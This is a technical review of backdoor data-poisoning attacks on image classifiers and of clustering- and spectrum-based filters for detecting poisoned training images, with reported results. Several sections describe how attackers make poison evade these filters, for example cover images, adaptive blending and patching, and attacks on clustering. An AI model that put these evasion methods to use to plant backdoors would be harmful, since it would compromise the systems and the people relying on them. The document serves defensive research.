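Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one behind the glasses trigger, proposed a filtering method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It relies on the idea that a poisoned network can give two images the same label for different reasons. The network labels an ordinary speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects the features of such a sign, but it gives a stop sign with the attacker's sticker that label because it detects a stop sign and the sticker. The two images should therefore produce different activations, which are the numbers a layer outputs. The method has six steps.

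1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training image through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer as the image's embedding.
3. Sort the embeddings by class.
4. Reduce each embedding to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
5. Run k-means with k = 2 on each class.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

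Six or 14 numbers worked about as well as 10. Chen and colleagues also tried DBSCAN and Gaussian mixtures, but found that k-means was best for speed and accuracy.

The first test of the method used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labeled as the next one, so a 4 with the pattern became a "5". With 10% poison, clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly into clean and poisoned. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted 58.6% correctly, below the 90% a filter would get by calling every image clean. With 33% poison, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, an early sign that k-means works better when a larger share of the images is poisoned.

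The traffic-sign test used pictures cut from video filmed from a car. The poisoned images were stop signs with something like a post-it note added, labelled as speed limits. Detection was perfect at 15% and 33% poison. At 10% or less, the network did not learn the backdoor, so the test does not show how well detection works at those levels.

Clustering still separated clean from poisoned images when a class had several natural subgroups it could have split along instead. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the clusters were 99.9% accurate. They were 100% accurate for a class of warning signs, including pedestrian crossings, road dips and traffic lights, poisoned with stop and speed limit signs. The likely reason is that training forces the network to separate 4s from 7s, which have different labels, but not 7s from 8s once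 they share one. In a plot of the embeddings, the poisoned digits lay close to clean images of the digits they actually showed.

### Which cluster is the poison?

K-means also splits a clean class in two, so the method needs a rule for deciding whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three rules on poisoned and clean versions of the same classes. The table shows some of their results. In the poisoned versions, poisoned data made up 30% of the warning signs and 15% of the other classes.

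| Class | Smaller cluster if poisoned | Smaller cluster if clean | Silhouette if poisoned | Silhouette if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digits 7 to 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The test that needs the least computation compares the sizes of a class's two clusters. A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class splits in proportion to the poison. But two clean classes split 70/30, almost exactly like the poisoned warning signs, so no size threshold can tell these cases apart. The user has to assume a maximum share of poison, and if that limit is 35%, the filter would delete 30% of the clean 4s.

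The silhouette score does worse. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.10 flags three of the clean classes in the table and misses the poisoned warning signs, while 0.15 misses the poisoned 2s, speed limit signs and warning signs. They also report that a class always scored higher when poisoned than when clean, though the two scores for warning signs are equal to two decimal places.

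The best rule for judging a cluster was to remove it, train a new network on the remaining images and use that network to classify the removed ones. The score is the number of removed images classified under their original label, divided by the number classified under the most common other label. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones between 3.5 and 316, so a threshold of 1 separated them all. The rule requires at least one more training run and depends on the poisoned images being mislabelled. With clean-label poison, where the labels are correct, the new network would still classify a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, and the cluster would pass as clean.

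A person can also inspect the clusters by eye. Chen and colleagues arranged each cluster's images in a mosaic of thumbnails, which made a group of stop signs with post-it notes under the label "speed limit" obvious. Even a dataset with 1,000 classes would need only 2,000 mosaics.

Once the user knows which images are poisoned, relabelling them and training the model further can be faster than retraining from scratch. On MNIST with 33% poison, this removed the backdoor after 14 passes through the relabelled images, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

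### Small shares of poison

K-means looks for the split that most reduces the average squared distance between points and their centres. Suppose the clean images of a class form a round, bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation s in every direction. A share e of the class is poison, in a cloud of the same shape whose centre lies at distance d from the clean one. The centre of the whole class is then ed from the clean centre and (1 − e)d from the poisoned one. Giving each cloud its own centre saves these squared distances, weighted by the two shares:

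(1 − e)(ed)² + e((1 − e)d)² = e(1 − e)d²

K-means could instead ignore the poison and cut the cloud in half along another direction. Each half of a bell curve has its centre √(2/π)s, or 0.80s, from the cut, so this saves about 0.64s². Splitting off the poison saves more only if

d > 0.80s / √(e(1 − e))

The poison must be at least 2.7s away when it makes up 10% of the class, 4.7s away at 3%, and 8s away at 1%.

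This illustrative calculation compares only two candidate splits. K-means can produce many others, real embeddings do not form round clouds, and the reduction to 10 numbers changes the distances. The separation is also imperfect near the threshold, because k-means puts the boundary halfway between the two centres. When the centres are 2.7s apart, about 9% of the clean images lie beyond that boundary.

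Natural subgroups raise the threshold further. If half the images in the "crane bird" class show the bird flying and half show it standing, with a distance D between the two centres, separating these groups reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centre by 0.25D². For poison that makes up 1% of the class to produce the same reduction, its centre would have to lie about 5D from the centre of the clean images. A network can make natural subgroups less distinct, as Chen and colleagues found with merged digits, but poison made up a large share of the class in their tests.

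In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) measured how Activation Clustering performs at different shares of poisoned images. They put a 3×3-pixel patch on MNIST digits, in one test with wrong labels and in another with correct ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC) of removal rate against false-removal rate as the threshold varies, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

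| Poisoned share of the class | AUC, wrong labels | AUC, correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | not tested |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | not tested |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.528 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 0.610 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.746 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 0.959 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | not tested |

The sharp improvement between about 5% and 13% fits the calculation, as does the weaker result for clean-label poison. Clean-label poisoned images show the same digit as the rest of the class, so only the trigger sets them apart, and a smaller d requires a larger e. The clean-label column is based on only three to five target classes because the attack often failed. At 55%, the method finds the two groups but deletes the clean one, because it assumes the smaller group is the poison.

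At about 10% poison, Chen and colleagues found nearly all the poisoned images, while Guo and colleagues removed only 39.5% on average. The two tests used different networks and triggers. Chen and colleagues also took the poisoned images for each digit from one other digit, whereas Guo and colleagues took them from all the others, which may have made the poisoned images cluster less tightly. The filter removed no clean images in Guo and colleagues' test, so the 39.5% may be an average of classes where it caught nearly all the poison and classes where it caught none.

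An attacker often needs only a small share of poisoned images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of 10 classes. Adding 250 poisoned images to one class is often enough to make the trigger work about 90% of the time.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, avoid forcing each class into two groups and score every image instead. Their paper appeared in the same month as Activation Clustering. They also train a network on the suspect data and work class by class. For each class, they subtract the mean embedding R̄ and find v, the direction along which the embeddings vary most. An image x with embedding R(x) receives the score

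τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The filter removes the highest-scoring images from every class and trains a new network from scratch. The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that number from each class.

The reason for looking in this direction is that poison stretches the class. Along the line between the clean and poisoned centres it adds e(1 − e)d² to the variance, the same term as before. If that makes this line the longest axis of the class, v points at the poison. Tran and colleagues prove that the poison separates from the clean images if

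d² ≥ 6σ² / e

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This requires a distance of 7.7σ at 10% poison and 24.5σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they made no attempt to find the smallest constant. Still, the distance grows with falling e just as it does for k-means, so scoring alone does not remove the difficulty with small shares.

The method worked well on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, using a coloured pixel, an X shape or an L shape as the trigger. In nine of the 16 runs they highlight, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250. Even then, the trigger worked on only 2.0% of test images after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The filter also detected poisoned images of cars when cats and dogs were merged into one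 class of pets.

The filter also removes many clean images, because the class the attacker chose is unknown and the filter therefore removes the same number from every class. With a limit of 500, it discards 750 images from each of the 10 classes. At least 7,000 of these 7,500 are clean, or 14% of the original dataset. Test accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, but the images furthest out along the main axis of a clean class are likely to be rare kinds, like the young gulls.

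Researchers still use the method, including on other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to poisoned program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where many participants jointly train a network without pooling their data. It flags any example whose score is well above the mean, rather than removing a fixed number of examples.

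### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance in a class may not separate poisoned images from clean ones. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that Spectral Signatures failed over a range of poison counts at which the attack worked. On a CIFAR-10 class with a one-pixel trigger, the attack began to work at about 64 poisoned images, but Spectral Signatures became unreliable below about 256. With 125 poisoned images, the trigger worked 63% of the time without the filter and more often with it, because the filter had removed clean images and so increased the poisoned share.

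The filter can miss poisoned images when the clean images vary more along another direction. Suppose the clean embeddings have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Poisoned images make up 2% of the class and lie 5 units from the clean mean along the second direction. They add 0.02 × 0.98 × 25, or 0.49, to the variance there, raising it to 1.49. The first direction still has the most variance, so the filter uses it, but along that direction the poisoned images are in the middle of the clean ones.

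SPECTRE first whitens the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that the clean ones have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, the two variances become 1 and 1.49, and the longest axis now points at the poison. The rescaling needs the variance of the clean images alone, but the user doesn't know which those are. Using the variance of the whole class, poison included, would scale both directions to exactly 1. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, all directions are then equivalent, and the filter finds the poisoned one only by luck. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which stays close to the true mean and variances of bell-shaped data even if an adversary has corrupted a small share of the points.

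The number of images such estimators need grows with the square of the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, but its embeddings had 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE keeps only the k directions in which the class varies most. If k is too small, it may discard the poisoned direction, and if k is too large, the estimate becomes unreliable. Even k = 60 could fail completely, so the method includes a procedure for choosing k.

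The last step is the score. An attacker can divide the poisoned images into two or three groups, give each group a different pixel as its trigger, and use all the pixels together on test images. The poison then extends in several directions, and a score based on one direction misses some of it. The squared distance from the centre covers every direction, but it also picks up the ordinary variation in all of them. Hayase and colleagues combine the two with

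τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here h is the whitened embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix of the whitened class, which records its variance in every direction, and I is the identity matrix. Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. With α = 0, the score is the squared distance divided by k. As α grows, the score gives more weight to high-variance directions, until only the direction with the largest variance matters. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. The table shows how many poisoned images each score left in the class.

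| Trigger | Poisoned images | Left by squared distance | Left with α = 4 | Left by longest axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two groups | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three groups | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

When the trigger was a single pixel, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every poison count tested. However, it requires a rough estimate of how many images are poisoned and a separate step to identify the class the attacker chose.

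### SCAn

An attacker can also make the poison resemble its class more closely. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first examined how much of a poisoned image's embedding comes from the trigger. They took 200 traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, added a box as the trigger and gave them the attacker's label. The trigger then also worked on more than half of the images across all classes, and on 98.7% of pictures that showed no traffic sign. The network had learned to respond to the trigger largely independently of the sign.

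The shortcut explanation differs from Chen and colleagues' explanation, in which poison stands out because it resembles the class it came from. Under both explanations, wrong-label poison should form a separate cluster. Only the shortcut explains why clean-label poison also separated in Guo and colleagues' tests when the share of poison was large.

Tang and colleagues then designed an attack that removes the shortcut. The attacker adds cover images to the usual poison. These carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels, so the network can fit the data only by considering the trigger and the sign together. With 2% poison and 0.1% cover images in the dataset, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the chosen source class and on 12.1% of the others. In a two-dimensional plot, the poisoned and clean embeddings of the target class overlapped, and silhouette scores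 from Activation Clustering no longer distinguished that class from the others.

Their own filter, SCAn, appeared at a conference in 2021. It compares the suspect class with the others instead of examining it alone. It treats each embedding as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The identity μ is the same for every image in a class, and the variation ε (not the share of poison here) covers things like lighting and angle. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same pattern in every class. A poisoned class then has two identities instead of one.

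The program estimates the pattern of variation, a covariance matrix S, from a small set of verified clean images. Tang and colleagues tried sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training data. For each class it then looks for two subgroups:

1. Assign every image to one of two groups at random.
2. Estimate an identity for each group, μ₁ and μ₂.
3. Compute the direction S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), which best separates them given the usual variation.
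4. Reassign each image according to its position along that direction, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether two identities fit the class much better than one. The loop resembles k-means with k = 2, except that S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which every class varies. Whitening in SPECTRE has much the same effect, but SPECTRE estimates the normal variation from the suspect class itself and needs no verified images.

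The assumption of equal variation is plausible for traffic signs and for faces, since anyone can smile or turn their head, but less so for scraped images. WebVision's "lighter" class contains many unrelated pictures and varies far more than "tractor", so two identities might fit it better even if no one has poisoned it. Guo and colleagues also note that SCAn fails when the trigger differs from image to image. SCAn took more than seven days on a desktop processor with embeddings of 9,216 numbers.

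### Cluster Impurity and CCA-UD

Two other filters estimate the number of groups from the data, and neither assumes that the smaller group is the poisoned one. Xiang and colleagues published the earlier one, Cluster Impurity, in 2019. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the method fits a Gaussian mixture to each class and picks the number of groups with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra groups. It then blurs the images in each group and classifies them again. If many of the predicted labels change, the blur has probably destroyed a trigger. The test can detect poison even when it makes up most of a class, but not when the trigger survives blurring. It also misses clean-label poison, because a correctly labelled 7 is still classified as a 7 after blurring.

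Guo and colleagues' own method, CCA-UD, uses DBSCAN and a more general test. It also needs a small set of verified clean images from every class. It first compresses the embeddings to two numbers with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and runs DBSCAN on each class with a radius of 0.8 and a minimum of 20 neighbours. It discards the outliers. For each cluster, it then goes back to the full embeddings:

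1. Compute the mean embedding of the cluster.
2. Subtract the mean of the verified images of the same class.
3. Add this difference to the embeddings of verified images from all other classes.
4. Count how many of them the network now assigns to the suspect class.

If the cluster contains a trigger, the difference should be mostly the trigger's effect, and adding it to a frog or a ship should make the network predict the attacker's target class. The difference for a harmless subgroup, such as cranes in flight, should change few predictions, so a clean class can split into any number of clusters without losing images. The same reasoning applies to wrong-label and clean-label poison, because in both cases the network has learned to associate the trigger with the target class.

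The next table gives the AUC for the wrong-label patch on MNIST, where Activation Clustering had failed at small shares.

| Poisoned share of the class | Cluster Impurity | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 5.0% | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

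Like Activation Clustering, SCAn fails above 50% because it assumes the smaller group is the poisoned one. Cluster Impurity's good results depend on the trigger. Its average AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.178 when Guo and colleagues replaced the patch with a gradual change in brightness across the image, which blurring hardly affects. CCA-UD scored 0.996 on that trigger. On the clean-label patch, however, it averaged 0.981, slightly below SCAn (0.984) and Beatrix (0.990), a detector that compares correlations within embeddings.

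A high AUC means that a good threshold exists, but someone still has to find it without knowing which images are poisoned. Guo and colleagues set each filter's threshold on verified images, aiming for a false-removal rate of 5%. For Activation Clustering at a poisoned share of 35.9%, the AUC was 0.998, yet the chosen threshold removed no poison. Neither Activation Clustering nor Cluster Impurity had a single threshold that worked at all poisoned shares. CCA-UD's threshold worked much better, removing on average 98.3% of the poison and 5.1% of the clean images on the MNIST patch. At that false-removal rate, a dataset the size of WebVision would lose more than 120,000 clean images, although on CIFAR-10 the rate was only 0.2%.

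These experiments used digits, traffic signs, clothes, small photographs and the faces of 12 people, and poison was the only fault added deliberately. Scraped classes also contain clusters of ordinary errors. If a search for "horse" returned a group of sea horses, CCA-UD would add the difference between sea horses and horses to images of other things, and would probably keep the group if few of those images were then classified as horses. CCA-UD is designed to find backdoors, so it can't replace a filter for wrong search results. The attackers in these tests also didn't adapt their poison to CCA-UD, as attackers did in a separate 2023 comparison of four of the older filters.

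### Deep k-NN

An attacker using clean-label poisoning without a trigger may need to alter as few as five frog images to make a network classify one aeroplane photograph as a frog. Such a small group is hard to find by clustering the frog images.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare each image's label with those of its neighbours. Poisoned frog images must lie near the target aeroplane image in embedding space to work, so most of their neighbours are aeroplanes. For every training image, the filter finds the k images with the nearest embeddings, from any class, and removes the image if its own label is not the most common among them. This requires the clean images of each class to cluster together, but not the poisoned ones.

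If k is more than twice the number of poisoned images, the poisoned images can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. They could still be the largest group if the other neighbours came from many classes, but Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes. The defender can therefore choose a large k without knowing the exact number of poisoned images.

Peri and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10. In feature collision, each poisoned image has an embedding close to the target's. They tested 16 sets of 50 poisoned images separately, each set aimed at its own target, with k = 5,000. In the convex polytope attack, the embeddings of the poisoned images surround the target's, which works better when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. For this attack, they used 102 sets of five poisoned images, each set hidden among 500 images for fine-tuning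 a pretrained network, with k = 50. They included only sets that succeeded without a filter.

| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
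| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

The one-class SVM is a standard outlier detector that draws a boundary around the bulk of a class. After filtering with Deep k-NN, none of the attacks succeeded, including the one where a poisoned image remained. Deep k-NN also removed few clean images. In the feature collision test, it removed about 300, or 0.6% of the dataset, for each set of 50 poisoned images.

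The best values of k were between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. With a smaller k, poisoned images that lie close together can make up most of one another's nearest neighbours, so the filter may keep them. With a larger k, the neighbours include images from other classes, and the filter begins to remove correct images. Test accuracy drops sharply when k exceeds four times the class size.

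Peri and colleagues caution that the filter may be less effective against poison that doesn't produce this pattern in the embeddings. The conditions were also favourable, because the network that computed the embeddings had trained only on clean images. Someone with only scraped data would need a trustworthy network from elsewhere.

Unequal class sizes, which are common in scraped data, cause a further problem. If the dataset contains few aeroplane images, they can't outnumber the frog images around the target. In the experiments, protection weakened once the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the others. Copying its images until the classes were equal restored nearly perfect protection. Copying can't help if the target belongs to no class in the dataset, because there are no correctly labelled images of its kind to surround the poison.

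## Poisoned images that form no separate cluster, 2013–2023

Most of the attacks used to test the first poison filters were not designed to evade clustering. The filters' success could mean that poisoned images always form their own cluster, or only that early attackers had no reason to prevent it. Computer security researchers had faced a similar question several years before the first backdoor experiments, when they used clustering to sort malicious software whose makers might well want the sorting to fail.

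### Attacks on clustering algorithms

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds samples that spoil how other data is clustered, from obfuscation attacks, in which he alters his own samples to join an existing cluster without changing the other clusters. An attacker who wants poisoned images to pass a filter would use obfuscation, though spoiling the whole clustering might also protect them.

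Biggio and colleagues tested single-linkage clustering, which was common in security tools. It starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between clusters by their two closest members. Merging stops when the closest clusters are farther apart than a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 3.5, the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11 form two clusters, because the gap between 4 and 10 is 6. Adding a point at 7, which is 3 away from both 4 and 10, merges all seven values into one cluster.

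A shorter cutoff would separate the two groups again, but it can also break up loosely spaced groups. An added point can therefore lead to splits as well as mergers. In a test on 990 handwritten digits (0s, 1s and 6s), adding about two crafted images, or 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from three to 100, the maximum allowed. Nearly all of them still contained only one kind of digit. Random images had no such effect because each was so far from everything else that it formed its own cluster.

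In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups programs by what they do when run. On a collection of older malware, crafted programs amounting to 2% of the data reduced 40 clusters to five, and at 5% only one cluster remained. They concluded that about 3% could ruin the clustering completely. The attack was weaker on malware from 2013, where it never merged all the clusters. Both studies assumed an attacker who knew the data, the features and the algorithm, so their results show the worst case.

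K-means is less sensitive to a point placed between two groups, because it uses averages instead of closest members. With k = 2, it puts the added 7 with 10 and 11 and otherwise leaves the groups unchanged. A distant point does more damage. If the added value is 100, it first joins 10 and 11 and moves their centre to about 40. Because 10 and 11 are then closer to the other centre, they join the clean group, leaving 100 in its own cluster. A filter that deletes the smaller cluster would remove 100 and keep both bad values.

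*Some issues in robust clustering* (Hennig, 2023) describes this as a general effect. When the number of clusters is fixed, one sufficiently distant outlier forms its own cluster and forces two real clusters to merge. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) illustrates the same failure and describes a remedy from 1997, trimmed k-means, which leaves out a fixed share of the most distant points whenever it recomputes the centres. Trimming one point in the example restores the original groups. However, the user has to choose the share, and trimming removes unusual correct images as readily as bad ones.

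A single stray image is unlikely to cause this problem in a large class. Suppose 150 of 5,000 images are poisoned and form a distinct group. By the earlier calculation, k-means would isolate one stray image instead of the poison only if that image lay more than about 12 times as far from the clean images as the poison does.

An attacker can move other samples across a cluster boundary by altering just one. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) gives a theoretical argument that this is possible for k-means, and its method can keep the altered sample from becoming an outlier. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) reports the same effect on handwritten digits with Ward's method, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones.

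Obfuscation matters more for filtering. In a 2013 study, Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that they joined the cluster of 6s. The altered digits still looked much like 3s at that point, and the other clusters were intact. Larger changes worked less well because some of the altered digits separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues thought k-means might resist poisoning better than single linkage, but not necessarily obfuscation.

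These digit experiments clustered raw pixels, which an attacker can edit directly. Backdoor filters cluster embeddings instead. An attacker who only supplies images can't set the embeddings directly and has to influence what the network learns.

### Attacks designed to prevent separation

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues showed that poisoned images need not form a separate cluster. Their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that poisoned images keep embeddings similar to those of clean ones.

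They compared these with six earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned images each time, or about 3% of the target class. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each of four filters removed, averaged over three runs. The last column is the silhouette score for the poisoned and clean images of the target class.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette |
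|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Blended picture | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |
| Faint noise, different for each image | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 0.39 |
| Pattern, different for each image | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| Single source class, with cover images | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.29 |
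| Adaptive-Blend | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |

SPECTRE, the strongest of the four, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in every earlier attack but almost none in the two new ones. After filtering with SPECTRE and retraining, the Adaptive-Blend trigger still worked on 69.0% of test images and the Adaptive-Patch trigger on 94.8%. Without a filter, they worked on 76.5% and 97.5%. The ordinary blended trigger worked on 89.0% of test images, so preventing separation made the blended trigger less effective.

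Activation Clustering had already missed two of the earlier attacks entirely. One of them, the faint noise, had a silhouette score of 0.39, so its poisoned images were well separated from the clean ones. The filter probably failed because the poisoned images made up only 3% of their class, and k-means does poorly on groups that small. The filter's results near 33% suggest that it caught almost all the poison in one run out of three and none in the other two.

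Removing most of the poisoned images did not always stop an attack. Spectral Signatures removed 87.8% of the poisoned images that each carried a different pattern, leaving about 18 of 150, yet the trigger still worked 72.4% of the time. It removed only 63.5% of the images poisoned with faint noise, but that attack's success rate fell to 1.1%.

In 2019, an attack by Tang and colleagues that used a single source class defeated Activation Clustering's silhouette test. Qi and colleagues later found that its poisoned images separate clearly when the network trains with standard data augmentation (small random changes to the training images, such as cropping or mirroring). Whether poisoned images form their own cluster therefore depends on both the images and how the owner trains the network, and an attacker who publishes images on the web can't control the training.

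The filters detect the new attacks much more reliably as the number of poisoned images approaches 1,000, because the network learns a strong response to the trigger despite the attacker's precautions. But using few poisoned images is not enough to hide them. When Qi and colleagues used only 50 images with the ordinary blended trigger, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit a flat boundary between the poisoned and clean images, and found that a small difference remained between the two groups. They leave open whether an attacker who only supplies data can remove this difference completely. A filter without labelled examples of the poison has no direct way to find that boundary, because the images may vary far more along other directions in the embedding space.

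Images poisoned with ordinary backdoors commonly form a separate cluster, but poisoning can work without one. A class may therefore still contain poisoned images even when a filter finds no suspicious cluster.

### Triggers that are ordinary features

Even when images with a trigger form a cluster, the filter needs a criterion for removing it. Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. A user could set a minimum cluster size, treat sparse regions as noise, or require outliers to be farther from the clusters than the clusters are from one another. Each option requires decisions that depend on the subject, which he argues no automatic method can make from the data alone.

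Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a similar argument about poison. Many filters borrow from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a distribution with a known form, such as a bell curve, and that an adversary chooses the rest. Departures from that form can reveal the adversary's points. Nobody has a comparable description of how natural photographs are distributed, and without one, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature in the data.

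In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. The hats therefore worked as a backdoor trigger, but a photograph of a cat in a hat is also plausible.

The second example required no change to the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a network trained on ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues say the tennis ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions. They also cite an earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that antlers make networks trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to classify an image as a deer.

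Two datasets could contain exactly the same images and labels, even though an attacker staged the photographs of cats in hats in one and cat owners took them for fun in the other. A filter that uses only images and labels must produce the same result for both, so it either keeps the attacker's photographs or deletes the owners'. It can do better only if it relies on an assumption about what normal data or an attack looks like.

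Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by the assumption each makes, and describe how each can fail:

- **Poisoned images have separate embeddings.** The attacks by Qi and colleagues violate this assumption.
- **The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size.** A hat is large, but it doesn't look suspicious.
- **Poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones.** Clean-label poison can help, because a correctly labelled cat with a trigger is still a useful picture of a cat.
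- **Features that appear in many clean images are enough for good accuracy.** If so, a defence can guarantee that a small number of poisoned images won't change the result. Many useful features are rare, however, so in practice the guarantee covers few poisoned images unless the user accepts lower accuracy.

The attacks by Qi and colleagues prevent poisoned images from forming a separate cluster. Images of cats in hats could form a distinct cluster, but the filter would have no sound rule for deciding whether to remove it.

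### What the argument establishes

The examples show that a universal detector would need an assumption, but they do not formally prove it. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that, under their own statistical definition of the problem, universal detection, which must work regardless of the adversary, is impossible unless the data can take only very few different values. Images can take far more, since even a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each.

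Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios, as successful methods have shown. Their theorem rules out a detector that works against every possible attack, but not one that works against small stickers. SPECTRE's success against six earlier attacks and its failure against the two new ones are both consistent with the theorem.

The indistinguishability argument applies most directly to clean-label poison, because wrong labels are themselves evidence of poisoning. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, which lists every object in each picture, for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. Jeans, for example, appear in pictures of skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. Such pictures become poison only when someone gives them a false label. In one of the paper's examples, relabelling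 every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" would make the pencil a trigger.

Someone who knows what a table looks like could spot those false labels without knowing anything about the trigger, but the thought experiment excludes knowledge from outside the dataset. Verified images, a network trained on other data, or a record of where each picture came from could also distinguish two datasets that look the same. The argument therefore applies only to filters that rely on the scraped images and labels alone, and SCAn and CCA-UD already use a small verified set as well.

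Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, take the view that if a tennis ball can control a network's answer, the network's owner has a problem whether or not an attacker intended it. They examined 56 models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, that had been trained normally on data nobody had deliberately poisoned. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65.

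One of these natural triggers is a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. It made a standard ImageNet classifier assign the chosen wrong label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a planted trigger that covered about five times the area.

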